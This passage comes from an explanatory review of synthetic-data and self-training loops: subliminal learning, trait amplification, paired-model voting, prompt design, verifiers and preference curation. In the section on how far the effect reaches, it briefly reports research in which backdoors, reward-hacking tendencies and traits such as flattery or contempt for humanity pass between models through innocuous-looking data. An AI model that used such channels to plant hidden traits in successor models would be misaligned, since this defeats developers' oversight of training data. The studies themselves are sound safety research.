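Δ · s = η Σ |J(x)Δ|²,

which can never be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student's first step does not go against the generator's change, and it goes partly along with it if the outputs reveal any of that change.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the shared start matters. Both weights begin at zero, the model's output on number prompts is 2a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Training the generator to prefer owls raises a to 0.1, which moves its number output to 0.2. A student trained only to match the 0.2 changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the number output, and ends at a = 0.08 and b = 0.04. It has acquired 80% of the generator's preference from numbers alone. A student whose number output is b − 2a can also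 match the 0.2, but it ends at a = −0.08, a weaker preference for owls than it started with.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees only the first step. Once the student's weights have changed, J(x) is different and the overlap could disappear. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits, and a student with the same starting weights then learned to copy only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

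Over 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The cosine between the gradient for copying and the gradient for reading digits averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from every update whenever the cosine was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students copied the extra outputs just as well. As with shared errors in voting, the small alignment had a large effect because it was usually in the same direction, in this case over about 300 steps.

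### How far the effect reaches

In language models, Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. An instruction to love cats moves the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and a student trained on the numbers the teacher then writes learns a similar shift. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the numbers have the strongest effect on the model that wrote them.

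The effect can depend on the prompt and the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights instead of the whole model. One Qwen model showed a preference for wolves in 50% of answers when the prompt began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 13% without it. The rate before this training was 9%. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights.

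Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also found it between different models, which contradicts the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that generator and student must share their starting weights. Sharing starting weights still made a big difference in their results for number sequences. They counted a run as a success if the student's probability of naming the chosen animal was higher than in every control run.

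| Generator and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

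Every row has far more successes than chance would produce. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models needed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The advantage of a shared model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of sampled numbers.

Part of the hidden signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect, and OLMo students 5 to 36%.

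Models can pass on more than preferences in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that better letter counting, a hidden backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent task also transferred, though the results were sensitive to the exact setup. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits increase together, and that the student often gains more of a related trait than of the teacher's own trait.

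In most closed loops, the generator and the student are versions of the same model, and hidden traits pass most easily between such models. Deleting every mention of a trait from the data would not stop that trait from passing to the student.

### Whether a trait grows over generations

A trait can pass from one generation of models to the next without getting stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with traits that were openly visible in the training data. They first trained models on a small set of examples of one of seven traits: mystical bliss, harmful advice, hopelessness, superstition about luck, flattery, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or contempt for humanity. Each later generation restarted from the original model and trained on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The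 trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

Most traits held steady or faded. When the models wrote documents, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. When they answered questions, superstition about luck grew in a chain that began with 24 examples but faded almost to zero in one that began with 26. Larger samples kept bliss steady, for 20 generations in some chains, but did not strengthen it. This is roughly what iterated learning predicts when every generation starts with the same prior.

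Roe and colleagues used new random seeds to rerun the question-answering chains that had shown amplification. Amplification recurred in 43 of the 170 runs that kept the first trained model and in 1 of the 170 that retrained it. The second figure is limited evidence that retraining prevents amplification, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait and had nothing to amplify.

The results changed with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to simulate users who always prefer the newer version. When each generation started from the previous one's weights, bliss and superstition about luck grew reliably, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew. Restarting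 each generation from the original model removed nearly all of this growth. Training on documents instead of preference pairs produced no growth, even when weights carried forward.

A short calculation shows why the combination matters. Let p₀ be the original model's distribution over responses and p the latest model's. At the start of a generation that continues from the latest weights, the average push is proportional to

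Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) − Σ p₀(y) ∇ log p(y).

The first sum is zero whenever a model trains on all its own samples. The remaining term points in the direction that increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model fastest. Each generation therefore pushes the model further from the original in the ways it already differs. If a trait appears in 10% of the original model's responses and 30% of the latest model's, the push on the trait's logit is proportional to 0.2. Once the trait reaches 50%, the push is proportional to 0.4.

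After a restart, the student begins at p₀, so the rejected responses contribute nothing on average and the chosen ones move it towards the previous model, as in ordinary imitation. This holds only if training is brief, because enough training on the same pairs would move the student past the previous model whenever the penalty β is below 1, as it was in all these runs. Most generations consisted of one pass through 40 to 160 pairs. Scores rose in only one restarted setting, which combined a large dataset with a learning rate that did not decline, and the rise stopped after the second generation.

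Amplified traits usually made the models less coherent. In the question-answering runs, a model with an extreme belief in luck replied mostly in emojis, and documents became short and repetitive. Preference training damaged coherence less, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, although sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues consider preference training the most worrying setting because a model could become strongly biased and still seem to work. Their datasets were small and they used only 12 test questions per trait, so the rates may differ in commercial training.

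### Labels from another model

Labels from a frozen checkpoint weaken the feedback in majority voting but keep that checkpoint's mistakes. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two language models at the same time. Each model samples 12 answers to a question and receives a reward for every answer that matches the other model's majority vote.

Suppose that models A and B give the correct answer with probabilities p_A and p_B, and that all wrong answers count as one. If V(p) is the chance that a vote is correct when each sample is correct with probability p, the average changes are

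rate of change of p_A = q(p_A) × [2V(p_B) − 1]

rate of change of p_B = q(p_B) × [2V(p_A) − 1],

where q is positive and shrinks to zero as a model becomes certain. A's probability rises when B's vote is more likely right than wrong, whatever A itself prefers. This removes the self-confirming push within each model, though the pair can still confirm each other's mistakes.

If the two models disagree, each moves towards the other. When p_A + p_B is 1, one model is as far above one half as the other is below it, so they move at equal speeds and meet at one half. When the sum is above 1, the model that was wrong crosses one half first and both become right. When the sum is below 1, both become wrong.

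| Chance of a correct answer | Each model uses its own votes | Each model uses the other's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | One ends right, one wrong | Both end right |
| 80% and 10% | One ends right, one wrong | Both end wrong |

Yang and colleagues use the first row to show the benefit. If each model is the strong one on half of the questions, exchanging labels raises both from 55% accuracy to 100%, whereas training on their own votes would leave them at 50%. In the second row, both models start at 45% and fall to zero. Under the theorem, exchanging labels enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up right, and equally enlarges the set from which both end up wrong. Exchanging labels therefore helps only if the more confident model is usually right when the two disagree.

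It did help in their experiments. The table shows average scores on seven tests of mathematics, code and science. The two smaller models trained as one pair and the two larger models as another. One model in each pair worked from reworded questions.

| Model | Before training | Own votes | Other model's votes | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
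| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

The margins over correct labels are too small to show that training on a peer model's answers works better than training on correct ones. The gain in stability is more convincing. By the end of training, both larger models scored about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than the same models trained on their own votes, whose performance had deteriorated by then. Training two models takes twice as much compute, but the advantage remained when Yang and colleagues made the comparison with equal compute.

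A peer can help even if it is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained alongside the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 58.2% alongside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although both partners started with lower scores. The best partner came from another family, whereas text from another family was the worst choice in the experiments with unprompted text. The results probably differ because the student here writes its own reasoning and takes only a final answer from its partner, so the partner's text doesn't need to suit the student, and a partner that makes different mistakes is more useful.

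Before training, Yang and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of paired models overlapped on 500 mathematics problems. When the models came from different families, exactly one was right on 29 to 33% of problems. The figure was 19 to 25% for two models from the same family or one model sampled twice. Pairs from the same family also grew more alike during training. By the end, their votes agreed on about 80% of problems, compared with 68% for pairs from different families.

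The most dangerous overlap occurs when both models give the same wrong answer, because neither model's vote can then correct the other's. This happened on 1.8% of problems for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.2% when Qwen2.5-7B was sampled twice. But Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B, which come from different developers, shared a wrong answer on 4.4% of problems, the same rate as Qwen2.5-3B sampled twice. Mathematics problems also have many possible wrong answers, so two models agree on one less often than they would on a common misconception. Two models that learned from the same web pages could both vote for Sydney as the capital of Australia and then reward each other for that answer.

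## Changing the prompt and the source material in synthetic-data pipelines

Most developers who make synthetic training text prompt the generator with an instruction, a topic or a whole web page. These inputs bring very different amounts of outside information into the loop.

### How much a prompt brings in

One way to measure the information in a prompt is −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability a model gives the prompt. This is the information the model could not have predicted. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) collected 620,000 topics from Wikipedia pages for *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, and a topic chosen at random from that list carries log₂ 620,000, or about 19 bits. For real text, the number of bits per token is the log₂ of the model's perplexity. OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, has a perplexity of about 11 on its training corpus, so each token carries about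 3.5 bits. Documents in one widely used web corpus average 1,243 tokens, according to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026).

| Prompt | Bits that vary between documents |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 |
| One fixed instruction | 0 |
| One of 620,000 topics | 19 |
| The same, plus one of 20 personas (such as "a nurse") | 24 |
| 64 tokens of a real document | about 220 |
| A whole real document | about 4,300 |

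These are rough upper limits on new facts, since much of the surprise in real text lies in the wording. A fixed instruction affects what the model writes, but the documents it produces differ only because of random sampling.

### One document, rewritten

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego. The customer who wrote it calls Caffè Calabria the best in the city, although it closes very early. Café Lestat buys its beans from Calabria, but the customer thinks Lestat's baristas can't make excellent espresso. A faithful rewrite could turn the post into a table.

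| Coffeehouse | Beans | Coffee | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffè Calabria | Calabria | Best cappuccino in the city | Closes very early |
| Café Lestat | Calabria | Disappointing espresso | Average baristas |

The table changes the form of the post, but all its facts come from the customer, so a generator without any knowledge of San Diego could have written it. The generator would also have copied any mistakes in the post. Rewriting can also lose content. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, web pages rephrased as Wikipedia articles averaged 708 tokens.

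Yang and colleagues constrain their generator less. They find pairs of similar documents in the training corpus, train a model to predict one document of each pair from the other, and then have it write new documents from real ones, without written instructions or a stronger model. Given the coffee post, their generator wrote that Café Lestat was "by far" the stand-out and praised its baristas, which is the opposite of what the customer said. Automated fact-checking found errors in 15.1% of documents from a generator trained on 10 billion tokens of real text, 8.7% of documents from one trained on 50 billion, and 1.8% of real documents.

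### The OLMo-2 study

Some studies of self-training report improvement and others report collapse. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed that researchers who found improvement mostly used capable models with carefully designed prompts or filters and measured task scores, while those who found collapse mostly used small models with plain sampling and measured perplexity. They therefore combined capable models with plain sampling and measured both outcomes.

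The experiments used checkpoints of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models from the end of the first stage of pretraining. In each of three rounds, the current model generated one billion tokens and then continued pretraining on only those tokens. The prompts contained 0, 3 or 64 tokens from the original pretraining corpus. The table shows the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, and the perplexity on that corpus (lower is better).

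| After three rounds | 7B: tasks | 7B: perplexity | 13B: tasks | 13B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| Empty prompt | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 3-token prompt | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| 64-token prompt | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

Every chain ended worse on both measures, though the task scores fell by only 0.9 to 2.2 points. The only improvement along the way was in the larger model's perplexity, which reached 9.32 after a single round with an empty prompt. In a separate measurement in the same paper, it worsened slightly, from 10.50 to 10.60, so the improvement may not be real.

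Filtering by perplexity improved task scores slightly. Nakamura and colleagues had the 7B model write three billion tokens, then kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, as measured by the same model. After one round, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text. The middle third kept the task score at its original level, but perplexity was slightly worse with every filter than with unfiltered text.

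Training on real text for the same length of time gave mixed results. One billion tokens of the curated text from OLMo-2's second training stage raised the 7B model's average to 60.6. The same text left the 13B model at 65.3, and more text from its original corpus took it to 65.1, compared with 64.5 after one round of training on its own output. So the 13B model's task average didn't improve on real text either, although its perplexity did. In another control run, the 7B model reportedly gained 19 points on a reading test from one billion more tokens of its original corpus, which is hard to believe.

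Longer prompts slowed the decline in text quality. With empty prompts, GPT-4o preferred the 7B model's writing to passages from the original corpus in 10.8% of cases in the first round and 1.4% in the third. With 64-token prompts, the figures were 19.1% and 12.9%.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on "human-designed, strategic synthetic pipelines that inject external intelligence". They infer this by elimination and did not run such a pipeline.

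### Gains without a stronger teacher

Qwen2.5-0.5B improved after training on its own unprompted text, which is an exception to a strict reading of that conclusion. Two experiments with real documents test the conclusion more thoroughly.

Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of real text, repeated 20 times, averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. When documents from their generator replaced 75 billion of the repeated tokens, the average rose to 50.0%. A model trained on 200 billion distinct real tokens reached 53.2%, so the synthetic documents provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. In a run five times as large, they provided 48%, though the gain was only 0.8 points.

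Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, ran a similar test with written instructions. They pretrained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on a stronger model's rewrites of 1,000 of those documents as mathematical expositions, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. These examples totaled 7 million tokens, about 0.1% of the amount used in pretraining. The rewriter then rewrote the whole collection, and they trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites.

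For each of four model sizes from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture had a lower loss than the best run on real text alone. Loss is in bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of test text. At the largest budget, the 3-billion-parameter model ended at about 1.16 on the best mixture and at 1.51 on repeated real text, because it had overfitted the repeated text. Stopping the real-text run at its best point would have given 1.24, which is the fairer figure to compare with 1.16.

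These results support part of Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion. How the procedures were designed mattered, but the procedures added very little outside knowledge, because nearly all the facts were in documents the student also read. A learner with limited computing power can evidently benefit from seeing the same information presented differently.

Unlike the OLMo-2 loop, however, both experiments gave the generators whole documents, kept real text in the training mix, and used students that were short of real text to begin with. Both also ran only one round, so neither shows whether the gains would survive repeated generations. A direct test would rerun the OLMo-2 loop and change only the prompts.

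### Rewrites, textbooks and natural text

Microsoft's Phi models popularized textbook-style synthetic data in 2023, and the WRAP method did the same for rephrased web pages in 2024. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training over 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral-7B, an open model, to rephrase web pages as clean prose or as questions and answers, and to write textbook chapters from keywords.

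Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. Models trained on a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at the larger data budgets. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on one third textbooks overtook one trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on two thirds textbooks did worse than the web-text model. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may come from cleaning it up.

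Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, preferred a larger synthetic share.

| Study | Model sizes | Training tokens | Measure | Best share of rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 200M to 1B, in the search for the best share | 1 to 50 billion | Loss on varied text | About 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2B | 21 billion | Average of 12 benchmarks | 60 to 80% |
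| Roberts and colleagues, using an outside rewriter | Up to 22B | About 75 billion for the largest | Loss on varied text, with generation costs counted | Under 10% for small budgets, 32% for the largest |

The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Training on text rewritten as tables raised scores on a reading test by almost 19 points over the best web corpus but lowered scores on a test of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that part of such a gain may come from training on text laid out like the benchmark. In Roberts and colleagues' experiments, the best share also depended on the test, reaching 100% for mathematics and code.

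Adding real text helped in every format that Niklaus and colleagues tried. Replacing half of the tutorials with web text raised the average score from 12.3 to 14.3, but replacing half of the mathematics problems raised it by only 0.1 points. The quality of the real text also matters. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), models with 500 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, did poorly when trained on the output of two rewriting methods alone. Adding an equal amount of real text made both methods better than ordinary web text when a classifier had picked the best of both halves, but a random mixture was less reliable.

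### What variety predicts

The simplest measures of diversity count distinct word sequences or check how far a file can be compressed. Others convert each text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how similar the lists are. Chen and colleagues instead ask a language model to sort ten texts at a time into groups. If batch i has Cᵢ groups with an average of Sᵢ texts each, the score over N batches is

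(1/N) Σ Cᵢ/Sᵢ.

Ten texts that form five pairs score 5/2 = 2.5, and ten that form two groups of five score 2/5 = 0.4.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on mixtures of real and synthetic text. More diverse synthetic text correlated with better benchmark scores, especially after instruction tuning. Using more topics helped, but generating too many documents on each topic made the data repetitive. Varying the style and intended audience worked best. But the datasets also differed in size, generator and share of real text, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

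Niklaus and colleagues blame a lack of variety for the poor results of one generator, Qwen 3. When they asked it for 10,000 mathematics problems, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, a pattern they call template collapse. Their figures for all six generators make this explanation less convincing.

| Generator | Distinct openings in 10,000 texts | Equations correct | Average student score |
|---|---|---|---|
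| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 57% | 16.6 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 71% | 15.5 |
| Granite 3 | 1,627 | 62% | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 72% | 14.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 68% | 14.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 79% | 14.5 |

Falcon 3 came second with few distinct openings, while Gemma 3 came fifth with nearly as many as SmolLM2. The openings come only from mathematics problems, but the student scores are averages over four formats. Niklaus and colleagues report a correlation of only −0.29 between uniform formatting and student performance. They suggest that SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks is another reason for its lead. SmolLM2 also wrote the least accurate equations of the six models, so a student's high average score is poor evidence that its training text was correct.

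Other results are no clearer. In the OLMo-2 study, the 7B chain with 64-token prompts ended with the least varied text and the best task scores. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary web text had a wider vocabulary than any synthetic set and word frequencies closer to the test data, yet mixing it with rewrites gave better models than using web text alone.

### Revising without training

Variety can also shrink when a model repeatedly revises its own answer, even if its weights don't change. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. Each of 144 sequences had ten rounds, in which the model received its previous answer and an instruction to improve it.

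Without outside help, the share of the text that changed in each revision fell from 19.3% in the early rounds to 8.7% by rounds six and seven. The drop was largest for Claude 3 Haiku, from 14.3% to 2.3%. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the answers were changing less without becoming more correct. *Context Collapse* uses that term for a related problem, the deterioration of a model's context during one long piece of reasoning.

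In half of the sequences, DeVilling supplied one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact. The amount of change then rebounded from 14.8% in round two to 19.0% in round four. These percentages measure rewording, though, and the paper doesn't report how many wrong answers the check corrected. Any new text in the prompt might cause some rewriting, so the experiment needed a comparison with a false or irrelevant check.

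### Facts, design and the generator's knowledge

A synthetic-data pipeline may work because its source documents contain useful facts, because its designers chose a good task or format, or because the generator model encodes knowledge that the student model lacks. Most pipelines combine these factors, but some comparisons help separate them.

Kang and colleagues' comparison of rewrites with textbooks shows the value of source documents. Mistral-7B wrote both, but it wrote each rewrite from a whole web page and each textbook from keywords alone. Rewrites worked well as either a third or two thirds of the training data, whereas textbooks helped only as a third. The instructions also differed, so the facts in the pages may not explain the whole difference. Even poor pages can be useful sources. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality web corpus with rewrites of low-quality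 pages, the student model's average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0.

In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, the prompt affected scores more than the size of the generator did. With the same generator and source pages, scores ranged from 11.8 when the prompt asked for extracted knowledge to 15.3 when it asked for mathematics problems. When generators with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters all wrote mathematics problems, scores ranged only from 14.7 to 15.3. But the researchers compared the prompts on the same benchmarks they used to report the final results, which probably makes the best prompt look a little better than it is.

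The clearest evidence for the generator's knowledge comes from the largest run by Roberts and colleagues, in which SmolLM2 rewrote educational web pages. SmolLM2's training data included a great deal of code, which the web pages mostly lacked.

| Test text (bits per byte) | Student, web text only | Student, 32% rewrites | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
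| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Programming languages account for a third of the average improvement from rewrites. On Wikipedia, the student was already better than SmolLM2, the rewriter, without rewrites, and adding them helped only slightly. The student beat SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 sources with about a tenth as much training compute, so a rewriter's ability does not limit the student's. But if an earlier version of the student, trained on the same web pages, had produced the rewrites, they would not have contained SmolLM2's knowledge of code.

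## What filters and verifiers add, and where they lead

A developer can also bring outside information into a loop by filtering the data after the model has written it. In each generation, the model produces a batch of outputs, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the student trains on the accepted outputs. The verifier can be a program, a person or another model.

Suppose half of the outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it keeps 450 correct and 150 wrong, so 75% of the training data are correct. Filtering has tripled the ratio of correct to wrong outputs, from 1:1 to 3:1, because 0.9 divided by 0.3 is 3. If the student reproduces the kept data exactly and the acceptance rates stay the same, filtering the next generation triples the ratio again, to 90% correct. If a verifier accepts correct and wrong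 outputs at the same rate, the ratio doesn't change, however strict the verifier is.

The theory in *Beyond Model Collapse* also depends on how often a verifier accepts correct and incorrect labels. According to the summary of this theory in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), classifiers trained on labels with random errors switch sharply between complete failure and perfect accuracy.

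### A filter that favours one mistake

Random errors are the easy case. Suppose instead that 10% of the outputs in the first batch share a mistake that the verifier always accepts, such as a popular misconception, and that the verifier accepts only 12.5% of the other wrong outputs. It still accepts 30% of all wrong outputs in that batch, so a test on the batch would give the same two rates as before.

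| Generation | Correct, if all mistakes are alike | Correct, with a favoured mistake | Share with the favoured mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 17% |
| 2 | 90% | 79% | 20% |
| 3 | 96% | 78% | 21% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 64% | 36% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 38% | 62% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 3% | 97% |

The verifier rejects a tenth of the correct outputs but none of those with the favoured mistake, so the ratio of correct outputs to outputs with that mistake falls in every generation. Accuracy still rises at first because the verifier removes other errors, and the model is better after two generations than at the start. If training continues, the model ends up nearly always wrong.

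### The pull towards what the verifier believes

Yi and colleagues find a similar pattern in linear regression, where the learner estimates a list of weights θ*. Their verifier has its own belief about the weights, θ_c, and accepts a synthetic point (x, y) if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

Here r sets the verifier's tolerance, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and σ_c allows for noise. The learner receives only the verifier's verdicts. Yi and colleagues choose inputs that split the problem into separate estimates of single numbers, and one such estimate is enough to show the mechanism.

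Let the current estimate be m. The model generates values from a bell curve around m with standard deviation σ, and the verifier accepts those within a distance w of its belief c. Let T(m) be the average accepted value, which becomes the next estimate if the sample is large. When m equals c, the verifier cuts off both ends of the curve equally, so T(c) = c. Elsewhere the slope of T is

v = (variance of the accepted values)/σ².

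Cutting off the ends of a bell curve always reduces its variance, so v is below 1 and each generation brings the estimate closer to c. At w = 2σ, the verifier rejects only about 5% of the values when the model's estimate is close to c, but v is 0.77, so the gap between the estimate and c shrinks by about 23% per generation.

This pull can help in the short run. If the first estimate comes from n real values, its expected squared error is σ²/n. After one generation with N accepted values, the error is roughly

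(1 − v)²(c − truth)² + v²σ²/n + vσ²/N.

The first term is bias from the verifier, the second is the remaining original error, and the third is new sampling noise. With 100 real values, v = 0.77 and an unbiased verifier, the new estimate is better once N passes about 190. With unlimited synthetic values, the squared error falls by 40%. A biased verifier still helps if its belief is within 0.28σ of the truth. But with 10,000 real values, its belief must be within 0.028σ, so a verifier that improves a weak model can make a strong one worse.

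Over many generations, the verifier's bias determines where the estimate ends up. In an example with σ = 1, a true value of 0, a verifier centered on θ_c = 0.1, and a first estimate of −0.3, the estimate is about −0.01 by the fifth generation, close to the true value. It then rises past 0 and settles at 0.1. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to θ_c if the number of accepted points grows without limit. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit. With a fixed number of accepted points, the estimate keeps moving randomly around θ_c. Without a verifier, T(m) = m, so larger samples can reduce the noise, but the estimate has no tendency to move toward any particular value.

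Yi and colleagues tested filtering with a verifier on a small generator of handwritten digits that began with only 500 real images. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the generator retrained on the 10% of its images that the verifier rated most realistic. They selected images separately for each digit so that digits that are easy to draw wouldn't dominate the training data. Image error fell quickly and then levelled off, with a low of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, quality got much worse.

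The best verifier had learned from all 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator had seen. Its choices therefore passed on its knowledge of real digits to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline.

A third test used news summaries. A small language model trained for 15 rounds on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human ones. It improved for several rounds and then levelled off. This filter needs a human summary of every article, so the test was of verification with labels.

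### Strictness and its costs

Even an unbiased verifier can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that measures each answer's true error and accepts the answer if the error is below a threshold. When training updates only some of the model's weights, tightening the threshold lowers the final error at first, but eventually raises it because too few examples survive.

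They also find that some randomness in the generated answers helps. If the regression model generates answers without noise, every accepted answer lies exactly on the line the model already fits. Refitting then returns the same line, even with a perfect verifier, because the verifier has only selected questions the model could already answer. With more randomness, the model sometimes produces a better answer than its usual one, and the verifier can keep it. When the threshold is small enough relative to this randomness and training updates all the weights, the influence of the original error shrinks geometrically over repeated rounds.

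A verifier's selections may also be biased because it has access to only a small, unrepresentative share of the data, as in the groups of hospitals that Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, instead train a filter to pull estimates back towards the truth, using outside information from labels that mark samples as good or bad. They say that the error vanishes even if every generation has the same number of samples, but their theorem also assumes that the noise in each step shrinks to zero, which a fixed sample size does not ensure.

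### Selection by preference

People often filter generated data without meaning to. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when models train on such choices.

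They assume that each output x has a rating r(x) and that a user picks it from K candidates with probability proportional to e^(r(x)). When K is large, one generation changes the model's distribution to

p_new(x) = p(x) e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r under p).

After t generations, each output's probability is its original probability times e^(t·r(x)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Reinforcement learning with a penalty β = 1/t for moving away from the original model gives the same formula. Each round of selection therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty, even though the model never receives a reward.

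Small differences in rating become large differences in share over many generations. If two styles start equally common and one is rated 0.1 higher, its share is 73% after ten generations and 99% after fifty. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the rating, rises in every generation by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The process therefore stops only when all remaining outputs have the same rating. In the end, only the top-rated outputs are left, in their original proportions to one another.

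The regression result looks less severe because each generation in that setting adds fresh noise of the same size, so the outputs keep their spread whatever the verifier does. If the student also learned the spread from the accepted values, the spread would start to narrow immediately.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a generator of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, it made 50,000 pictures, and the researchers selected 2,500 based on ratings. When the rating was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the generator was making almost only airplanes after ten rounds. In another run, the rating was the classifier's confidence in the class it predicted. This rating was not meant to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more uneven.

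Real data limited the effect. With two real pictures for every selected one, the classes stayed about equally common while the average rating still rose before levelling off. However, the guarantee behind this result bounds the distance from the real distribution only if the ratio of selected to real data is below 1/(K − 1). For a choice among four pictures (K = 4), selected ones must make up less than a quarter of the training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data does not protect the model if people choose with hostile intent.

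### Confidence as the filter

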